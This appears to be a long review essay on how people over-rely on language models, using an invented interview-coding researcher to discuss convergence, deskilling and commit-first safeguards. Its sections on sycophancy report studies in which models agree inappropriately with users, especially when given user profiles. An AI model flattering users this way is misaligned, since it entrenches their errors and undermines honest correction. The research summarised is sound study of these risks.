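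People who doubt a model's answer may ask the same model about it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a model for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in all three tasks. People who let more of it into their final answers tended to skip the task's details at the start and copy whole sections of the model's text. Some asked the model follow-up questions because they were unsure, then accepted the misinformation anyway. People who let in less misinformation tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted.

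These patterns don't show what caused the over-reliance. The researchers had set the time limits so that participants would need the model's help, told them to use it, and warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take the work seriously. Copying could have been a sensible response to those conditions. Still, when the researcher in the interview study asks a follow-up question, he gets only a longer version of the same interpretation, unless he also goes back to the transcript.

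Many people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers on a test that included the bat-and-ball puzzle, which anyone can check by adding two prices. People are probably no more independent when they have no such way to check. But none of these experiments tested that directly, because their measures of over-reliance all relied on questions with correct answers.

Researchers could measure an interpretation's influence without knowing which label is correct. They could show the price remark to three randomly chosen groups of coders, one with "cost" as the model's label, one with "distrust" and one with no label. Suppose 40% of the coders without a label chose "cost", against 70% of those who saw "cost" and 15% of those who saw "distrust". The model's label would then have determined the choice of at least 55% of the coders. Some might have changed their minds for good reasons, so researchers would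 also need to test the same label and reasons attributed to a colleague. If the colleague's label influenced people just as much, the problem would be deference to suggestions in general, as the older work on survey coding implies.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can lead scientists who adopt the tools' interpretations for years to believe they understand more about the world than they do. They distinguish several forms of this illusion.

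In an *illusion of explanatory depth*, scientists mistake a tool's explanation for their own understanding. The researcher might read the model's account of why patients distrust the clinic, find it clear, and notice only when a colleague questions him that he can't say which remarks support it. In an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test. In an *illusion of objectivity*, they believe a tool has no standpoint, or represents all standpoints, when it reflects those of its training data and its makers.

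Messeri and Crockett make an argument about the scientific community but did not test it with an experiment. The closest evidence concerns the first illusion. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people overrate how well they can explain things after searching the internet. The higher confidence of people with access to a chatbot fits this pattern, although being confident in an answer is different from believing that one can explain it. Researchers could measure the illusion in science by asking scientists to rate their understanding of a model-assisted result, having them explain it without the model, and seeing how far their ratings fell.

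Scientists can also have these illusions without AI. A researcher may overestimate how well he understands a co-author's statistics, and a field may spend decades on the questions that suit its favourite instrument. Messeri and Crockett's concern is stronger where many scientists use the same few tools, because colleagues who might have noticed a gap would then have the same gap themselves.

Illusions of breadth and objectivity are also harder to detect than a wrong label. Suppose the model proposes "cost", "side effects" and "forgetting" as the codes for the whole interview study. The researcher could carefully check all 1,000 excerpts, correct every label that didn't fit, and have good reason to trust the coding, without ever considering whether the list should also have included "distrust".

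## Does repeated adaptation correct errors or entrench them?

If a researcher's list of codes leaves out "distrust", using the list once does limited damage. But if the researcher and a language model work from it for months, adapting to each other, they may come to agree on nearly every excerpt without noticing that the code is missing. Partners who adapt to each other tend to agree more over time whether or not they become more accurate, so growing agreement isn't evidence that their coding has improved.

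### A simple model of convergence

An invented example shows how agreement and accuracy can come apart. The researcher and the machine each estimate how many of 100 patients have stopped taking their medicine. He starts with *p* = 10 and the machine with *m* = 20. Pharmacy records that neither has seen would show that the true number is 12. In each round, he moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the machine's estimate, and the machine moves a fraction *b* of the way towards his:

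new p = p + a(m − p)

new m = m + b(p − m)

Each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a − b. The quantity bp + am never changes, because whatever one side's move adds to it, the other side's move takes away. The two estimates therefore settle at

(b × 10 + a × 20) / (a + b).

If a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the gap halves every round. The researcher goes from 10 to 14, 16 and 17, while the machine goes from 20 to 19, 18.5 and 18.25, and they settle at 18. They agree, but the researcher's error has grown from 2 to 6. The machine's error has fallen from 8 to 6, so a developer who tracked only the machine would record an improvement.

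If the fractions were swapped, the pair would settle at exactly 12, but only by luck. The equations don't include the true number, so nothing moves the pair towards it. The Metropolis-Hastings naming game differs because its listener compares each proposal with its own evidence.

Now suppose that someone sees a fresh sample of pharmacy records in each round and moves a further tenth of the way towards 12. The pair then always ends up at 12, but how quickly depends on who sees the records:

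| Who sees the records | Where the pair settles | Rounds until the researcher's error is back down to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | Never |
| Only the researcher | 12 | About 57 |
| Only the machine | 12 | About 15 |
| Both | 12 | 11 |

Showing records only to the researcher corrects errors slowly, because he adjusts towards the machine's estimate four times as readily as it adjusts towards his. His estimate keeps drifting back towards the machine's, which his corrections barely change. New evidence helps most when it goes to the partner that adjusts less.

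The evidence also has to be independent of what the pair already believes, as pharmacy records are. New interviews may not be independent, because if the researcher codes them with the list he and the model agreed on, they will seem to confirm the list however many he reads.

### From the machine to the person

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments in which people picked up a machine's bias. First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

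The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, matching the true average only 63% of the time. When a network can't predict individual answers, it can still improve its score by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by changing the training labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random, with 53% of them "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad". A machine trained on the researcher's codes might likewise exaggerate his leanings, especially on the kinds of excerpt he codes least consistently.

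Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. Before that, working alone, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time, and a slight bias in their early answers had disappeared with practice. For each of 300 more sets, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They chose "more sad" in 50.7% of their initial answers in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last.

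These people judged each set before they saw the network's answer to it, so they had absorbed the network's bias from earlier sets rather than copied that answer. Recording a judgement first can protect it from the machine's answer to the same question, but not from the influence of the machine's earlier answers.

Glickman and Sharot also varied whose answers people saw and whose they believed them to be, with 50 people in each group:

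| Answers came from | Participants believed they came from | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | A person | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | 51.5% (average of all blocks) | 11.3% |

People who knew that the answers came from another person did not become more biased. People switched their answers almost three times as often when the same kind of answers were labeled "AI". Both the network's stronger bias and people's willingness to follow a machine contributed to the growth in bias.

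Accurate machines had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right. They worked with three simple programs in turn: one always correct, one about 25 points too high, and one that was erratic but right on average. The correct program reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased program raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects grew over time in follow-up groups that worked with only one program. Participants thought the correct program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

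Repeated exposure can correct a person's errors or create new ones, and people can't reliably tell which is happening to them. But Glickman and Sharot tested only one pass through the feedback loop they describe, from people to a network to new people. They didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether further rounds would have increased the bias or levelled off. They also didn't test how long the acquired bias lasted. And people who judge faces in half a second have no time to weigh reasons, whereas the researcher can reread an excerpt.

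### From the person to the machine

In sycophancy, the influence runs in the other direction, from the researcher to the machine. In the simple model, a sycophantic machine has a large *b*, so the pair settles close to where the researcher began. His original error remains, and the machine's agreement seems to confirm it.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models are more sycophantic when they have information about a user. The researchers collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 American students and GPT 4.1 Mini, about 90 queries per student. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models replied without any context,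 with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student that software had generated from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Estimated change with conversations (points) | Estimated change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
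| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Oddly, the summary had more effect than the conversations it came from. One difference is that the summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. If so, a product's designers could do a good deal to control the effect by changing the instructions.

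The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's views only if the model could infer the student's politics from those conversations. This complicates the partnership view, because a shared understanding includes being able to predict what the other party thinks, and that ability also makes a machine better at telling its partner what they already believe.

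Some agreement is warranted, so *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The researchers sent 3,298 messages from invented users to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

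Length alone did not have this effect. A long stretch of unrelated questions about maths, science and coding, about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. Conversations of the same length with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they belonged to a different invented user. Jain and colleagues, however, found that Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more agreeable even after long conversations with no personal content. Together, the two studies suggest that the content of a long conversation usually matters more than its length, though some models are exceptions.

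Both studies measured single replies to a fixed context. They found that a model with a memory of its user is often more sycophantic than one without, but they did not test whether sycophancy keeps growing from the second week to the tenth. The profiles in these studies resemble a stored note that the researcher once felt cheated over a hospital bill, rather than a note about how he defines his codes, such as one saying that "cost" excludes insurance disputes. Nobody has tested whether notes about definitions make a model less willing to challenge his codes.

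People may encourage sycophancy by trusting sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which found that such replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the system and dependent on it. The researcher would then be most inclined to follow the system when it had done the least to test his view.

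### Five days with the same chatbot

Studies of single replies also miss changes in the person. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that some effects of AI appear only over many sessions, including persuasion too gradual to detect in any one conversation. They list several trials lasting three to twelve weeks, most of which measured feelings and relationships, such as loneliness or intimacy.

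*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, reports a five-day trial with 992 people. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions, one that received summaries of them, or one that received a profile based on a survey the person had completed beforehand.

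Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, rate it as more competent and useful, and be more willing to take its advice. Memory and profiles did not significantly speed up most of these changes, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute mainly to repeated exposure. In the simple model, *a* seems to rise with familiarity, even when the chatbot has no memory.

Personalisation did make some difference. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one, though those with the survey-based version then caught up faster. People whose chatbot had a memory disclosed more about themselves as the days went on, but didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.

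At the end, participants did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. People who had used the chatbot with a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

Exposure plausibly caused the changes, but the trial doesn't establish that it did. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to one from the effect of answering the same questions five days running. The topic also changed each day, and the analysis left out people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less. More important for entrenchment, relationship advice can't be checked against correct answers, so the trial can't show whether participants' greater readiness to follow the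 chatbot made their judgements better or worse. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, and they recommend studying how sycophancy and personalisation combine.

### When many people adapt to the same machine

A colleague might catch a mistake that the researcher and the model have come to share, but she is less likely to if she has adapted to the same model. Messeri and Crockett raise this worry about shared tools.

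Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that AI advice made individuals more accurate, but also made their answers more alike and reduced their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the machine does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people who had AI advice did far worse than groups who had none. Moghaddam and Alipour cite the study as evidence that repeated advice can erode the knowledge that made a person worth pairing with a machine.

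It sounds contradictory that better individuals should make a worse group, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose ten coders estimate the same number, each with an average squared error of 1, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the ten estimates reduces the squared error to 0.1, because the mistakes largely cancel out. Now suppose that advice from one machine cuts each coder's squared error to 0.6 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. The squared error of the average becomes

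0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.33.

Every coder has improved, but the group's squared error has more than tripled. A manager who compared coders one at a time would see only the improvement.

People who receive advice from a machine may not have forgotten what they knew. Someone who sets aside her knowledge whenever advice appears would give the same answers as someone who has lost that knowledge. But she could still contribute it if a colleague asked her before she saw the machine's advice.

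Ideas can converge, just as answers can. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative than those written without such help, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the ideas, even though readers got less variety overall.

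Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in research topics when they analysed 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics studied. The study is observational, and much of the AI it covers predates chatbots. Scientists may have moved towards topics with plenty of data because AI methods need it, which would narrow research even if no one had adopted an AI's opinions.

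People can pick up an AI system's biases just by seeing its output. In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. There was no such rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

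This process is called human-AI coevolution when it happens across a whole population. In a paper of that title, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which people's choices produce the data that train AI systems, and the systems' outputs then shape people's next choices. A language model doesn't need to be retrained on its own user for this to happen. If thousands of researchers publish studies coded with its help, the next version may learn from those studies that remarks about price are usually about cost. Pedreschi and colleagues offer a theory of the whole cycle, while the experiments on faces, stories and images each test only one part of it.

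### Building disagreement and fresh data into the loop

Supporters of partnership can reply that these results come from badly designed loops. In the experiment with faces, the network never used new evidence, and its judgments never changed. A partnership could give both sides new material in every cycle, require each to state its disagreements, and check their conclusions against something neither had produced.

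The case for fresh data is fairly strong. The simple model shows why it should work, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, repeated contact with the correct program improved people's unaided judgement. The small study of cybersecurity experts who used Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning is consistent with this.

Research on models trained on their own output suggests the same thing. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of models on data that included text or images generated by earlier ones. The models got steadily worse when generated data replaced the original data, but errors stopped accumulating when the researchers kept the original data and added the generated data. No people took part in this loop, and the result shows only that errors can stop growing, not that they shrink. Still, it suggests that the researcher should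 keep the codes he wrote before he began using the model, and include them whenever he updates it.

The evidence for built-in disagreement is thinner. Fügener and colleagues found that personalising the AI's advice to each person preserved more of the group's variety, whereas personalisation in the sycophancy studies tended to have the opposite effect. The difference probably depends on whether the system fits its advice to the gaps in a person's knowledge or to the opinions he already holds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out user profiles when a task calls for correction. They also found that, without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. The researcher might therefore get more honest objections by making it clear that he wants them.

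Moghaddam and Alipour propose safeguards for the loop. A system would test each update against the version in use before adopting it, be able to reverse it, and watch for signs that people's answers were becoming too alike. The proposals are sensible, but the paper illustrates them with an imagined factory aisle and doesn't test them. The first also needs a standard for judging whether an update is better. If that standard is agreement with the researcher, the test will favour the updates that have moved furthest towards his views.

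Pharmacy records can't show what patients meant by the price remark, but the researcher can look beyond his own reading and the model's. He could ask some of the patients what they meant. He could also give 50 untouched transcripts to a coder who has never used the model or seen the list, and ask her to write her own codes. If "distrust" appeared among them, he would learn that he and the model had agreed for months while using a list that was too short.

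## Do people keep the skills that checking a machine requires?

A coder who has never used the model can notice that "distrust" is missing from the list because she can read a transcript and think of her own codes. If the researcher can no longer do this, he can still approve the study's conclusions, but he cannot tell whether the model interpreted the interviews well. Heidari and Mohseni's test therefore requires the scientific community to keep its skills.

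Journalists writing about "deskilling" often fail to distinguish three effects. A researcher might make less effort while the model is available, for instance by skimming transcripts he knows it will read too. A student who has used the model since her first week might never learn to find themes herself. An experienced researcher might lose a skill he already had. Effort could recover as soon as someone switches the model off, but a skill that was lost or never learned takes time to build. Telling these effects apart requires taking the model away and measuring what people can do without it.

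Surveys don't show whether people keep the skills needed to check a machine. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) mention one by Gerlich (2025) that linked frequent AI use to worse critical thinking, and one by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. But people who already avoid hard thinking may use AI more, which would produce the same link. Someone who puts less effort into a report that AI has drafted might still write a good one alone. Glickman and Sharot also found that people are poor judges of a machine's influence on them.

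### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the control group practised without AI. The AI had the solution to every problem and would give it to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and immediately gave both groups the same three test problems, which they could skip.

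| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control | Solved, of those attempted: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted (last column, calculated from the others), which suggests that giving up explains only part of the gap.

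The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

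These experiments don't show the loss of an established skill, since adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just practised on about a dozen similar problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, while many people in the AI group had only copied answers. The AI group may also have become less willing to try. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers and they could skip problems without penalty, so people might persist longer at work that matters to them.

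According to the headline of Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, ten minutes of AI assistance can erode motivation. The article also quotes Grace Liu's concern that people will develop weaker skills if AI routinely removes the struggle that builds them. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because nobody retested the participants hours or days later.

### Learning a programming library

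Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts they had used a few minutes earlier.

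The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available points (the paper gives 17%). They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

None of the developers knew Trio beforehand, so this is experimental evidence of failure to learn a skill. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it, and the gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the number of errors independently of the AI.

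The experiment lasted about an hour, while professional skills take months or years to form. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting loss in performance, which suggests the effect can outlast a single session. Measuring the effect across a whole profession is much harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what those people learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

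Competitive programming partly avoids this problem because some contests ban AI and supervise entrants in person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 users of an open programming site to the entry lists of two such contests. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. The data are observational, but they illustrate why an employer can't judge skill from AI-assisted work alone.

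### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

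The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried. The decline was also steepest at the centres that had started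 with the highest rates, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so if doctors had only become worse at working without it, their detection rate with it should have been well above 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse without it. But a change in the patients or the workload would also explain why detection fell both with and without AI.

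Even if exposure to AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill, because they were still using the AI for other patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while AI helped them look for growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that removed the AI completely. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

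| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The examinations in the last phase took place, on average, four to six months after those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been an effect that disappears once doctors stop using the AI.

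The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden some harm.

Doctors can keep their detection skills while still using AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors who performed some examinations with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others didn't change significantly. This study wasn't randomised either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the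 Polish one, which Budzyń and colleagues have since described as "hypothesis-generating".

### Uses of AI that build skill

People who ask AI for explanations tend to do better afterwards than people who ask it for answers. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. In the programming experiment, four developers who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it generate code and then asked questions to understand that code averaged 86%.

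But the participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may reflect the kind of people they were. The remaining 12% of the fractions group said they hadn't used the AI, so they had practised much as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the problems compared with the control group's 77%. They probably differed from the average participant in some way that the easy screening test didn't detect, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

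Randomised comparisons are better evidence that the design of the help matters. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a system designed for learning gained 0.56 standard deviations more (interval 0.10 to 1.05) than people who used an ordinary AI assistant. The system's advantage over a model acting as a teacher was smaller and uncertain (0.34, interval −0.10 to 0.82). The study measured these gains immediately, and neither comparison shows that people learn more with the system than without AI.

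Giving feedback after a person's own attempt also has some experimental support. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, it improved people's own estimates. The control group in the fractions experiments learned in a similar way, by trying each problem and then seeing the solution if they got it wrong. An AI assistant could also let people try a problem before it offers the answer.

Both examples depend on reliable corrections, which nobody can give for the price remark. If the model disagrees with the researcher's code, he can still learn something by rechecking the transcript for evidence to decide between them.

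### Which skills a checker needs

Losing a skill, such as doing long division by hand, isn't always a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made this point about the Polish doctors in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can focus on something else. Doctors might spend less time scanning every frame and more time making sure that the camera has covered the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

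The skills a doctor needs to check an AI depend on the kind of error. To reject a false marking, she has to recognise healthy tissue in one place on the screen. To find a growth that the AI has missed, she has to search everywhere, so she still needs some of the vigilance that the AI was supposed to make less necessary. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this, and want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI.

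The value of the skill also depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose 1,000 remarks in the interviews concern side effects and the model misses 100 of them. If the researcher can find 60% of the missed remarks, 40 stay hidden, and if his skill declines so that he finds only 45%, 55 do. With a better model that misses only 10 remarks, the same decline raises the average number hidden from 4 to about 5.5. The case for letting old skills go therefore gets stronger as models improve, provided someone can still measure how often they fail.

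In programming, Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI writes more code, but people who supervise the AI will still need to find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it. Worryingly, the group that used AI in their experiment fell furthest behind on finding errors. Liu and colleagues add that some skills matter because others depend on them. A calculator can handle fractions, but a student who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra.

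The researcher could safely stop counting codes by hand or formatting tables. He would still need to recognise when a patient is hinting, apply his own definitions consistently and think of codes the model hasn't suggested. None of these experiments tested those skills. The reading task came closest, but its questions had correct answers.

He would also need persistence, and a lack of it would be harder to notice in his work than in the experiments. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem leaves the answer blank. If the researcher stops thinking about the price remark as soon as "cost" seems plausible, the excerpt still has a reasonable label, and readers of the study can't tell that he stopped early.

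## Which working arrangements protect independent human judgement?

Under a *commit-first procedure*, the researcher would have to record his own label for the price remark before seeing the model's label, "cost". Readers could then see whether he had a view of his own or had accepted the first plausible label.

### Committing to an answer first

Psychologists developed a procedure to study how people take advice from one another, in which participants answer a question before seeing advice and can then revise their answer. Experimenters now use it with AI. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. They then see either the AI's advice or a message that none is available, and can confirm or change their choice.

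Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test of whether such procedures reduce over-reliance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient with one lower in carbohydrates. In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. In others, they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, though they still followed many. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most.

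Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, reports that such procedures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such procedures failed, especially for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most likely to accept a machine's answer without thinking may benefit least.

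Committing first can also make people cling to their mistakes. For cases where the person and the machine disagree at first, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to the machine's right one, and how often they keep a right answer. In the knee study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists who disagreed with the machine kept 91% of their right first answers but replaced only 16% of their wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that saw the machine's diagnosis first, so it can't show how much of this reluctance to switch came from committing first. The result does fit the finding from 52 clinical studies that clinicians did better when they saw the advice while examining the case.

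The case for committing to an answer before seeing the machine's is stronger when nobody can show that the machine is more accurate. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled texts that allowed several defensible answers. People who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels, and they worked no faster than people without suggestions. The experiment didn't test committing first, which is meant to prevent this kind of influence.

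If each excerpt takes three minutes, the researcher would need 50 hours to code all 1,000 before seeing the model's label for each, which removes most of the reason for using a model. A random sample of 100 would take five hours. He should code the sample before seeing any of the model's labels, because Glickman and Sharot found that a machine's earlier answers influence people's initial judgements on later cases. He should also be able to record "unclear", since Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rarely admit to not knowing once an AI answer is available.

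### Explanations that make checking cheap

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. One reason is that an explanation can be convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide the model's failures.

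Explanations can still help if they make the answer easy to check. In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Many participants worked on mazes, where it is hard to find a way through a large maze but easy to see whether the AI's line crosses a wall. *AI Watchdog* cites a result that fits this account. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when shown no explanation, and least likely when shown the complete solution.

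In the earlier calculation, a three-minute check of whether a patient had stopped the medicine was worthwhile only if the model was wrong more than about 12% of the time. If the model quotes the sentence that supports its answer and the check takes 30 seconds, the threshold falls to about 7%. But a quotation can mislead a researcher who reads only that sentence and misses a contradiction ten minutes later in the interview.

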